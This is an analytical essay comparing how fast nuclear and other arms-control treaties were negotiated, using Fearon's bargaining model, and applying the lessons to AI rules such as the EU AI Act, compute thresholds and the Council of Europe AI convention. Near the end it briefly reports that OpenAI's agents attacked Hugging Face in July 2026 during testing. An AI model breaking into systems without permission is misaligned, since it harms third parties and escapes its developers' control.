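In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to address the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. He withdrew his draft resolution after dozens of governments abstained, then returned with a new version each year. The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* reports that Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco co-sponsored the 1960 text, which passed by 68 votes to none with 26 abstentions.

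Ireland concentrated on Washington, because only the United States could overcome the doubts of its NATO allies. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, Aiken waited impatiently for John F. Kennedy to replace Dwight Eisenhower as president in 1961. That December the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution containing the later treaty's central bargain. Nuclear states would not pass on their weapons or the knowledge to make them, and other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons.

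Almost four years then passed before either superpower proposed a treaty on the subject. The Assembly had sent the matter to a disarmament committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* names the multilateral nuclear force, an American plan for NATO allies to share in operating nuclear weapons, as the main obstacle. Moscow saw the plan as a way to give West Germany access to the bomb. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the spread of weapons more alarming but did not settle this dispute.

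The American and Soviet drafts of 1965 were far apart. The American draft of 17 August banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to the national control of another country, which left room for a shared NATO force. The Soviet draft of 24 September banned direct and indirect transfer, including to allied units under joint command, and had no provisions for inspection.

In the autumn of 1966, when the NATO force had lost most of its support, the American and Soviet co-chairmen began private talks, and by the end of the year they had tentatively agreed on the basic bans. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) concludes that these two governments determined the outcome of both articles, though Washington also had to bargain with its allies. Those consultations took much of the next eight months. On 24 August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts in Geneva, with the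 article on inspections left blank.

The drafts still needed the support of other governments. President Johnson said in his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967) that the issue was no longer that some nations had nuclear weapons and others did not. Many governments without them disagreed, and they asked for something in return for giving up the option of acquiring them.

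### What the non-nuclear states won, and when

They won most of their concessions in the nine months after the superpowers had agreed with each other.

| Demand | Draft of 24 August 1967 | Later text | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | A statement of intent in the preamble | Article VI, a duty to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | January 1968, with firmer wording in March |
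| Peaceful use | A right to nuclear energy and to exchange information | Article IV, which adds a duty to help others and covers equipment and materials | January and May 1968 |
| Reviews | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority wants them | March 1968 |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, followed by a vote on extension | January 1968 |

The superpowers had reason to make concessions, because a non-proliferation treaty without West Germany, Italy, Sweden or Japan would have missed many of the countries most able to build a bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* quotes Johnson's joke that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty". Washington asked governments around the world to support the August draft, and sent the U.S. State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* to embassies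 across several continents. Mexico was still proposing amendments when the treaty reached the General Assembly in the spring of 1968, and *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes American efforts to prevent them as partly unsuccessful.

The non-nuclear states did not get everything they wanted. They had asked for guarantees against nuclear attack, but the three nuclear powers in the talks offered only a Security Council resolution outside the treaty. Article VI, on disarmament, also has no deadline. The U.S. State Department acknowledges that the lack of progress on disarmament drew more criticism at the 1985 review conference than anything else about the treaty.

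The limited term, a concession from January 1968, turned out to be more useful because it gave non-nuclear governments bargaining power when the treaty came up for extension in 1995. The parties made the treaty permanent and, in a parallel decision, set 1996 as the date for completing a comprehensive test ban.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the seventh version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968, and 62 states signed it on 1 July. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the US Senate's approval until March 1969. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

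Middle and smaller powers therefore influenced the treaty at the start and end of the process. Ireland and its partners defined the aim between 1958 and 1961, and a wider group improved the terms in 1967 and 1968. They could do little about the dispute over NATO's nuclear force, which took up most of the years in between. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of weapons.

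### The comprehensive test ban, from 1954 to now

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear testing in April 1954. A month earlier, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Talks among the nuclear powers began in 1957, and the main difficulty was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake.

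Scientists from both blocs agreed in the summer of 1958 on a worldwide network of about 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. Within months, new American test data suggested that the network would miss more explosions than the scientists had thought. Washington therefore wanted more on-site inspections, which Moscow regarded as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. The two sides could not agree on a number, and in July 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

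That left underground testing, which the superpowers continued on a large scale. Formal multilateral talks on a complete ban opened at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. Two years later the draft still had about 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed words, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Officials from Egypt, Germany, Morocco and Australia were among those who led parts of the negotiation. Australia then tabled a complete model text, and in May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, offered his own version without brackets.

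India, which had first proposed the ban, blocked it. Its ambassador argued in the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* (1996) that the nuclear powers had refused even to discuss eliminating their weapons within a fixed period. India also objected to the rule that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, had ratified it. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included the states suspected of having nuclear weapons or being close to acquiring them. India saw this as pressure to join a treaty it had rejected. The UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty* records that India considered the rule unprecedented and contrary to customary international law.

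The Conference works by consensus, so India's objection on 20 August stopped it from forwarding the text. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, complained that India had gone beyond its "absolute right to agree or disagree", according to a United Nations (1996) report of his press conference. On 22 August Australia asked the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to adopt the same text. More than 120 governments co-sponsored the resolution. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996).

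Australia got around the consensus rule in three weeks, but it could not change the text without reopening the whole bargain, so the treaty still required ratification by 44 named states. A single state could no longer block adoption, but any of the 44 can still block entry into force. Egypt regretted the haste and told the UN General Assembly that more time might have resolved some of the disputes in Geneva. Egypt signed the treaty but is one of the nine states whose ratification is still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the others as the United States, China, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

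By August 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). The treaty has probably influenced behaviour even though it is not in force. The head of the organisation that runs its monitoring network counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because the end of the Cold War, voluntary moratoria and computer simulation also reduced the demand for tests. In late 2025 Washington and Moscow both threatened to resume testing, and neither would have broken a treaty in force by doing so.

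### An agency in under four years

Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. He wanted nuclear states to give the agency material for peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first wanted the use of nuclear weapons banned before any agency was created. The United States said it would go ahead without the Soviet Union and started drafting with a small group of allies, including Canada and Australia. Soviet officials later joined the talks.

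In early 1956 a group of twelve countries, now including the Soviet Union and India, revised the statute. A conference of about 80 states met for five weeks and approved it unanimously on 23 October. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, three years and seven months after the speech.

One reason countries could set up the International Atomic Energy Agency quickly was that it initially had something to offer almost every member and inspected very little. Countries without nuclear technology hoped to get it, and suppliers hoped to sell it. India and others fought the strongest inspection clauses, and the conference on the agency's statute accepted a compromise. The agency's first inspection system, adopted in 1961, covered only small reactors. Its standard inspection agreement for NPT members dates from 1971, 14 years after the agency opened.

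AI safety institutes could probably follow a similar path. A body that shares testing methods and helps members build expertise would be far easier to create than an inspectorate, and governments could later give it inspection duties. But as with the IAEA, the second step may take much longer than the first.

### Three quick agreements

The partial test ban of 1963 is the clearest example of a treaty negotiated quickly after long preparation. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July. The treaty was signed on 5 August and entered into force on 10 October. The technical work had taken place over the previous six years, and the missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Leaving out underground tests mattered more than either, because each of the three governments could detect the others' atmospheric tests with its own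 instruments.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed a more sudden shock. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. In mid-May Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called for an international warning system. Experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished drafting on 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted the convention on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later, because it needed only three ratifications.

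The experts drew on IAEA guidelines that were voluntary because governments had been unwilling to accept binding duties after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The convention requires little of its members unless they have an accident. It also lets them choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, an exemption that removed the subject most likely to cause a long argument.

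No comparable shock preceded the third quick agreement, the landmine ban, which Canada led. Campaign groups had been pressing for a ban since 1992, with evidence from doctors who treated people injured by mines. Governments first tried the UN convention on conventional weapons, the forum that later took up autonomous weapons. It worked by consensus, so the text its members agreed in May 1996 restricted mines but did not ban them.

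In October 1996 Canada hosted about 50 governments that wanted stronger limits on anti-personnel landmines. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines, although the treaty did not yet exist. Austria wrote the first drafts, and states discussed them in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before negotiating the final text in Oslo from 1 to 18 September 1997.

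The Oslo conference could adopt the mine ban treaty by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and for a delay, among other changes. When most governments refused, it left the talks and did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed in Ottawa, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia. Canada and its partners saved years by going ahead without the largest military powers, but the ban is weaker as a result.

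### Fearon on why lasting deals invite hard bargaining

Older theories of international cooperation held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that a long future helps states keep an agreement but argues that it also makes one harder to reach. If the terms will last for decades, small advantages add up, so each side has more reason to hold out for a better deal.

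Political scientist James Fearon builds a two-stage model. In the first stage, two states choose between two deals. Both states would gain from either deal, but they prefer different ones, so each waits for the other to give in. In the second, they carry out the deal and may be tempted to cheat.

Suppose a state's preferred deal is worth 1 a year to it and the other deal is worth 0, while having no deal costs it an amount *c* a year. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which both states discount the future. This rate is high if governments are impatient, or if they expect events to make the agreement irrelevant soon. If neither side gives in at the outset, the average wait is

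1 ÷ (*r* × (*c*₁ + *c*₂)) years,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs of having no deal. With a cost of 5 each and a 10% discount rate, which are Fearon's own example, the average wait is one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the wait. If the cost of having no deal were 0.5 for each state instead of 5, the wait would be ten years. A frightening accident would shorten talks in this model by raising that cost.

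The second stage limits how far impatience can help. A state that accepted the worse deal will keep to it only if its partner can detect cheating soon enough. If a year of undetected cheating is worth *a*, the longest detection delay at which the deal still holds is ln((*a* + *c*) ÷ *a*) ÷ *r*. With *a* set at 20, chosen only for illustration, and *c* at 5, the two stages compare as follows.

| Discount rate | Average wait for a deal | Longest detection delay the deal can survive |
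|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 months |
| 100% | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |

Governments that expect a deal to be short-lived should therefore settle quickly, but they need much faster verification for it to hold. If they do not expect to catch cheating in time, they have no reason to bargain seriously.

Fearon finds support in the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, where governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority expired. He also reads the early Cold War arms race as a contest of endurance. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and he did not want to give up that advantage for little in return. On this reading, the superpowers failed to limit arms in the 1950s partly because each expected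 better terms later and partly because they lacked ways to check compliance.

Fearon acknowledges most of his argument's limits. His model allows only two deals, whereas diplomats can usually find a compromise between them. When bargainers can offer compromises, standard theory predicts immediate agreement if they know each other's positions, but allows both quick deals and long delays if they don't. He also names other causes of slow talks, including complexity, scientific disagreement and the time governments need to build support at home. He offers examples rather than a systematic test of his argument.

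Fearon's model fits some of these treaties better than others. The dispute over the NPT's length is roughly what Fearon would expect, since governments that feared being bound forever accepted a 25-year term. The test ban was meant to be permanent, and the nuclear powers and India bargained hard over it. The landmine ban was also permanent, yet states finished it quickly. Fearon's remarks on talks among many countries help explain this. If a state holds out, the others may make a deal without it, and the fear of exclusion discourages waiting. Washington used that threat in 1954 when it said it would create an atomic agency without Moscow. In Oslo the majority did not need the United States, so American resistance could not delay them.

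### Would faster AI mean faster talks?

If a new leading model arrives about every seven weeks, a rule about today's models may matter for only a year or two. In Fearon's terms, the discount rate is high, which should shorten talks. Governments might quickly agree on how to report incidents this year, or how to test a particular kind of model, because the agreement would not bind them for long.

A small lead in frontier AI could also become permanent, as the designers of the coalition against superintelligence fear. If so, a two-year limit on training might determine which country leads for decades, and governments would bargain over it as if it had no expiry date. A government that expected to pull ahead would also have Dulles's reason to wait.

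Fast progress can also change the facts that negotiators rely on. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while the state of the art in AI may change during a negotiation. The test-ban talks faced a mild version of this problem after 1958, when one set of American data upset an agreed monitoring plan and the dispute over inspections continued for years. AI negotiators could receive similarly disruptive results every few months.

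Verification probably decides which effect is stronger. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron emissions even though the two looked identical. No comparable measurement shows that an AI model is safe. In the model above, a fast-moving technology requires quick detection, but even slow detection is unreliable for AI systems themselves. Counting chips or checking the electricity use of data centres would be easier, though it would reveal less about what the models can do.

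Rapid change seems likely to shorten talks on narrow, temporary arrangements that need little inspection, and to lengthen talks on limits to training. This judgment is based on theory and a few analogies, because governments have not yet negotiated a binding limit on frontier models.

### Which factor best explains speed?

The table sets out the six agreements in order of their final texts.

| Agreement | First proposal | Final talks and text | In force | Who led | Who could block it | Preceding shock |
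|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | December 1953 | Five-week conference, October 1956 | July 1957 | United States, with allies | No single state at the conference | Soviet thermonuclear test, 1953 |
| Partial test ban | April 1954 (as part of a full ban) | 15 to 25 July 1963 | October 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Any of those three | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| NPT | October 1958 | August 1967 to June 1968 | March 1970 | Ireland, then the superpowers | United States or Soviet Union | China's first test, 1964 |
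| Accident notification | May 1986 (earlier voluntary guidelines) | 21 July to 26 September 1986 | October 1986 | IAEA members, with Soviet support | In practice any member, since they worked by consensus | Chernobyl, April 1986 |
| Comprehensive test ban | April 1954 | January 1994 to September 1996 | Not in force | India, later Australia and the Netherlands | Any Conference member, now any of 44 states | Pacific fallout, 1954 |
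| Landmine ban | 1992 campaign, October 1996 invitation | 1 to 18 September 1997 | March 1999 | Canada, Austria, Norway | Nobody | None sudden |

Shocks only partly explain why some treaties were faster than others. Chernobyl clearly set off the accident convention, and the missile crisis helped the partial test ban. But treaties took many more years after the fallout of 1954 and China's test in 1964, which were also alarming, and the landmine ban moved quickly without a shock. Shocks seem to make governments want an agreement sooner without settling disputes about its terms.

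Preparation doesn't explain why some cases were fast and others slow either, because all six had some. The comprehensive test ban had the most elaborate technical preparation and the worst outcome. Preparation still looks close to necessary, since the final rounds would surely have taken longer without it. The number of countries matters even less. Three governments settled the partial test ban in ten days, but scores of governments finished the accident convention in two months and the landmine ban in 18 days of formal talks.

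Inspection is more closely linked to delay. None of the three quick agreements gave a standing inspectorate the right to search a party's territory. The NPT and the comprehensive test ban both included inspections and took years. MIRI notes that the 1991 START treaty, which had intrusive inspections, took nine years of intermittent talks. The IAEA's founders moved fairly quickly by leaving most of the inspection rules for later.

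The best single explanation, however, is whether an unwilling state could block the treaty. The three governments negotiating in Moscow all wanted the partial test ban once it excluded underground tests. After Chernobyl, no IAEA member wanted to be seen resisting a duty to warn its neighbours. Canada avoided the problem by inviting only governments willing to accept a ban on landmines. The NPT stalled until the superpowers settled their dispute over NATO, and the comprehensive test ban still cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it. Inspection requirements fit this explanation because they give governments a reason to refuse.

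This reasoning is somewhat circular, because historians often judge that a government was willing from the fact that it agreed quickly. The evidence is firmer where a state's objections were public beforehand, as with the Soviet campaign against NATO's nuclear force or India's refusal in the summer of 1996. Even so, the finding is more useful for predicting which talks will stall than for changing an unwilling government's mind.

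The United States and China are the states most able to block a limit on frontier AI training. A Canadian-style conference could produce a treaty without them in a year or so, but it would bind few of the companies that train leading models. Such a conference would be better suited to rules that members can enforce in their own markets. If Washington and Beijing ever agree on a joint draft, the NPT suggests that middle powers might have about nine months to improve it. At recent rates, the leading model would change five or six times in that period. The governments that gained most in 1968 knew what they wanted before the superpowers submitted their text, and there would be even less time to work that out now.

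These lessons come from six cases chosen because they are well known and ended with an adopted text, which biases them toward success. Fearon's argument implies a further bias, because governments that see no way to enforce an agreement rarely start serious talks, so the hardest cases do not appear in histories of negotiation. Other talks start but fail. Between 1995 and 2001, diplomats tried to negotiate an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that has none. The Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a complete compromise text in March 2001. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed.

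## Whether rules outlast the models they were written for

A treaty can limit the wrong thing by the time diplomats finish it, because engineers keep working during the talks. The best-known nuclear example is SALT I, the talks that led to the first limits on US and Soviet long-range missiles.

### The warheads SALT I did not count

The main SALT talks opened in Vienna in April 1970 and produced their first agreements in May 1972, according to FAS's *SALT 1*. Most missiles then carried a single warhead, so the number of missiles roughly indicated how many targets each side could destroy. Two months into the talks, the US Air Force put its first Minuteman III missiles into service. Each carried three warheads that could hit separate targets, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs).

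The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to build no new silos for land-based missiles and capped the launch tubes on submarines, but did not limit warheads. A history by the U.S. Department of Defense gives the ceilings on land-based missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could still put better missiles in its old silos. By 1975 it had installed Minuteman III in 550 of them, which raised the number of warheads there from 550 to 1,650 without breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in the mid-1970s.

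*SALT 1* also notes that the Soviet Union expanded its land-based force from about 1,000 missiles to about 1,500 during the talks. A freeze locks in whatever each side has built by the deadline, so both have a reason to build quickly. Companies that expected a cap on training would have a similar reason to start their largest runs early.

This episode is weaker evidence of slow diplomacy than it seems. The United States flight-tested MIRVs in 1968, before the talks began, so neither government was surprised. In 1970 Washington offered to ban MIRVs if Moscow accepted on-site inspection, and Moscow offered a ban that still allowed testing. Each could expect the other to refuse. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, argues that both governments avoided a ban because they wanted freedom of action, not because verification was difficult. Timing probably did matter for verification. Before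 testing was complete, each side could have policed a ban by watching the other's flight tests, but once MIRVs were in service, satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a study of the Nixon administration's part in the talks, concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizable buildup. The same talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences and lasted until the United States left it in 2002. The negotiators had defined defences mainly as interceptors, launchers and radars, and in 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of newer devices such as lasers. The Soviet government and leading senators disagreed.

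### When a new technology makes a ban cheaper

Technical change made the comprehensive test ban easier for the advanced nuclear powers to accept. For decades their weapons designers had opposed a full ban because they relied on test explosions to check that warheads still worked. By the mid-1990s, faster computers and laboratory experiments offered a partial substitute. In August 1995 President Clinton backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, after advisers concluded that the laboratories could keep the arsenal reliable without testing, and he promised them billions of dollars a year to do so. France carried out six final tests between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to collect data for its simulations, and then closed its Pacific test site.

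Replacing nuclear tests with simulation also gave other governments a reason to object to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India complained that the nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons in the laboratory while everyone else gave up testing. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and several opponents doubted that simulation could replace tests.

An equivalent for AI might be small, cheap models that did most commercial work well. Companies would then lose less from a cap on the largest training runs. But the better algorithms that make small models good would also help a developer build a model with a dangerous ability while staying under the cap.

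### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal defined AI by a list of techniques and placed most duties on systems with a risky intended use, such as screening job applicants. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. By December 2023 they had agreed to add a chapter on general-purpose models and to replace the list of techniques with a broad definition based on the OECD's.

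The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025), and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The older duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of those duties to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028. The first group will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

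The act survived the arrival of ChatGPT, but reopening the text took about a year and, as Leicht notes, nearly caused the act to fail. If lawmakers had finished in 2022, the law would have contained nothing specific about the most important AI products of 2023. Technology has not made obsolete the duties that governments later postponed. Employers still screen applicants with software, and the rules for that are late because standards bodies were slow.

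### A line at 10²⁵

Under the general-purpose chapter, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a possible source of "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model does not belong in this group, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

Regulators like thresholds based on computing power because they can estimate it before training begins, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Scholefield and colleagues describe such a threshold as an initial filter that picks out the models that deserve closer study without settling whether they are dangerous.

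A training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP becomes outdated in two ways. First, as training budgets grow, more models cross it. GPT-4 was among the first, in 2023, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at that scale by mid-2025. Second, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, far below the threshold.

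A compute threshold can also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. OpenAI has not published its training figures, but Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. OpenAI had probably put less compute into pretraining and more into reinforcement learning, which was bringing larger gains at the time. A threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered only GPT-4.5. Both models almost certainly exceeded the EU's threshold, and Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Even so, developers can now choose among several ways to use computing power, and experts disagree about whether a threshold should count only pretraining or also later training stages and the computing a model uses when it runs.

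Revising thresholds frequently would help. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest reconsidering them as often as every couple of months. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, so it could not make changes that often. The US equivalent, a duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, ended with a change of president. President Biden introduced it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

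A cap on computing power has the same weaknesses, with more serious consequences. Finke points out that AI would keep improving even if the cap were below what training runs usually use today, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. Governments that wanted to hold AI capabilities at a fixed level would have to keep lowering the cap.

### A convention written to last

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drafted the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. Negotiators held their first full meeting in April 2022 and finished the text in March 2024. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed people involved for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and found that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks because the AI Act was still unsettled, until EU governments gave them a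 mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began in spring 2023 and took about a year.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared during the talks, but the convention's text names no models or techniques that they could have made obsolete. According to the official commentary by the Council of Europe (2024), the drafters wanted the convention to be "future proof". They borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system because it was abstract enough to stay valid as the technology changed. They also applied the convention's duties to everything people do with a system, from design to retirement, so that it would cover unforeseen risks.

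The drafters gave up a good deal of content for this. According to the commentary, the convention creates no new human rights obligations. Governments must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, and existing laws may be enough. Each government also decides whether to apply the principles to private companies or address the risks from companies another way. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, had refused to sign without this choice. Norway chose to apply the principles to companies.

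The EU insisted on exempting national security. American officials had wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because that would make it harder for governments that abuse human rights to join. Campaign groups warned that the treaty might be little more than symbolic. Hoxtell notes that companies' attendance at the meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, by which time they could see that the treaty would require little of them.

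The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed all three member ratifications. It had already been open for more than 25 months, longer than the 20 months the NPT took to enter into force, although the NPT imposed much heavier duties.

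Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from a Hungarian business site, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to suggest two reasons why governments have been slow to ratify a treaty that demands little of them. Ratification takes parliamentary time, legal checks and sometimes new legislation, whereas a signature already lets a government present itself as a supporter of rights-based AI rules. Governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that will begin work once the treaty is in force. It would interpret the treaty's vague terms and monitor how countries apply them, and its interpretations could gradually narrow what governments may do at home while their competitors remain free. The vague wording may therefore have made the treaty easier to sign but harder to ratify, because nobody knows how the conference will interpret it. The EU could ratify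 first because its AI Act already does most of what the convention asks.

A treaty can use general wording and still impose specific duties. Hoxtell compares the convention with the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, which remains in use. That treaty is also technology-neutral, but it requires its parties to criminalize specific acts, such as breaking into a computer system. Intruders have changed their tools many times since 2001, but the definition still applies.

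### Tests that wear out

Some proposals would base thresholds on what a model can do instead of on computing power. That would remove the problem that GPT-5 exposed, but someone would have to measure those abilities, and tests have been going out of date faster than countries make treaties.

Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch released its 50 problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If governments had opened talks in July 2025 on a treaty whose duties would begin when a model scored 50% on Tier 4, that threshold would have looked distant. Models would have passed it within 14 months, long before a three-year negotiation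 ended. The treaty would also have needed someone to verify scores, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026.

Mathematics scores are only an indirect sign of danger, so a treaty would need tests of abilities such as hacking. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list every harmful ability in advance. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. He proposes starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs succeed more often with AI than without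 it. Such trials take months, and a newer model may overtake the one being tested before they finish.

Governments would also have to accept one another's results without seeing the questions, because developers could train on any that testers published. Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of this measurement problem, since explosive yield, unlike an AI score, is a physical quantity that means the same thing in every test. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons. American experts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from earthquake readings and repeatedly concluded that some had exceeded the limit. The estimates were disputed partly because the same explosion produces different readings in different rock. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure.

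### Four kinds of rule

These cases involve four kinds of rule, which age differently and need different kinds of checking.

| Kind of rule | Example | How it ages | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named technology | SALT I's limits on missile launchers | Badly, once engineers find a way around the named item | Usually easy, because inspectors or satellites can count objects |
| Numerical threshold | The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | Steadily, so governments can partly plan for it | Fairly easy for computing power, hard for test scores |
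| Duty to test and report | Tests of new models before release | Slowly, because testers can change the tests | Easy to confirm that a test took place, hard to judge whether it was good enough |
| Ban on an outcome | The ban on nuclear test explosions | Very slowly | Depends on whether outsiders can detect the outcome |

Finke finds a similar trade-off when he asks what conditions should allow a limit on AI to be relaxed. The more closely a condition tracks the real danger, the harder it usually is to verify. He thinks governments that were very afraid of AI would care more about accuracy, while less worried ones would want a condition they could check.

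Bans on outcomes can cover technology developed later, but enforcing them depends on detecting violations. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". Scientists learned to splice genes a year later, and the ban covered engineered germs without amendment. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing it. The ban on nuclear tests is just as broad but much easier to police, because seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion. An AI model that helps someone plan an attack leaves no comparable signal.

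Suppose governments had adopted one rule of each kind in March 2023, when GPT-4 was new. A rule that named GPT-4 would now cover a model several generations out of date. The 10²⁵ threshold would still cover the largest models but would miss many smaller models that are better than GPT-4. A duty to test each company's best model before release would have applied to every leading model since, including Fable 5.2. A ban on AI systems breaking into computers without permission would still be current, and OpenAI's agents would have violated it when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

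The duty to test would not have prevented that attack, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a call for mandatory tests before deployment, which would also start too late to prevent accidents of this kind. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University that would apply to more of a model's life. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator about models with serious hacking abilities. The risk rating would cover the model as people will use it, with its tools and safeguards, and evaluators would revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures.

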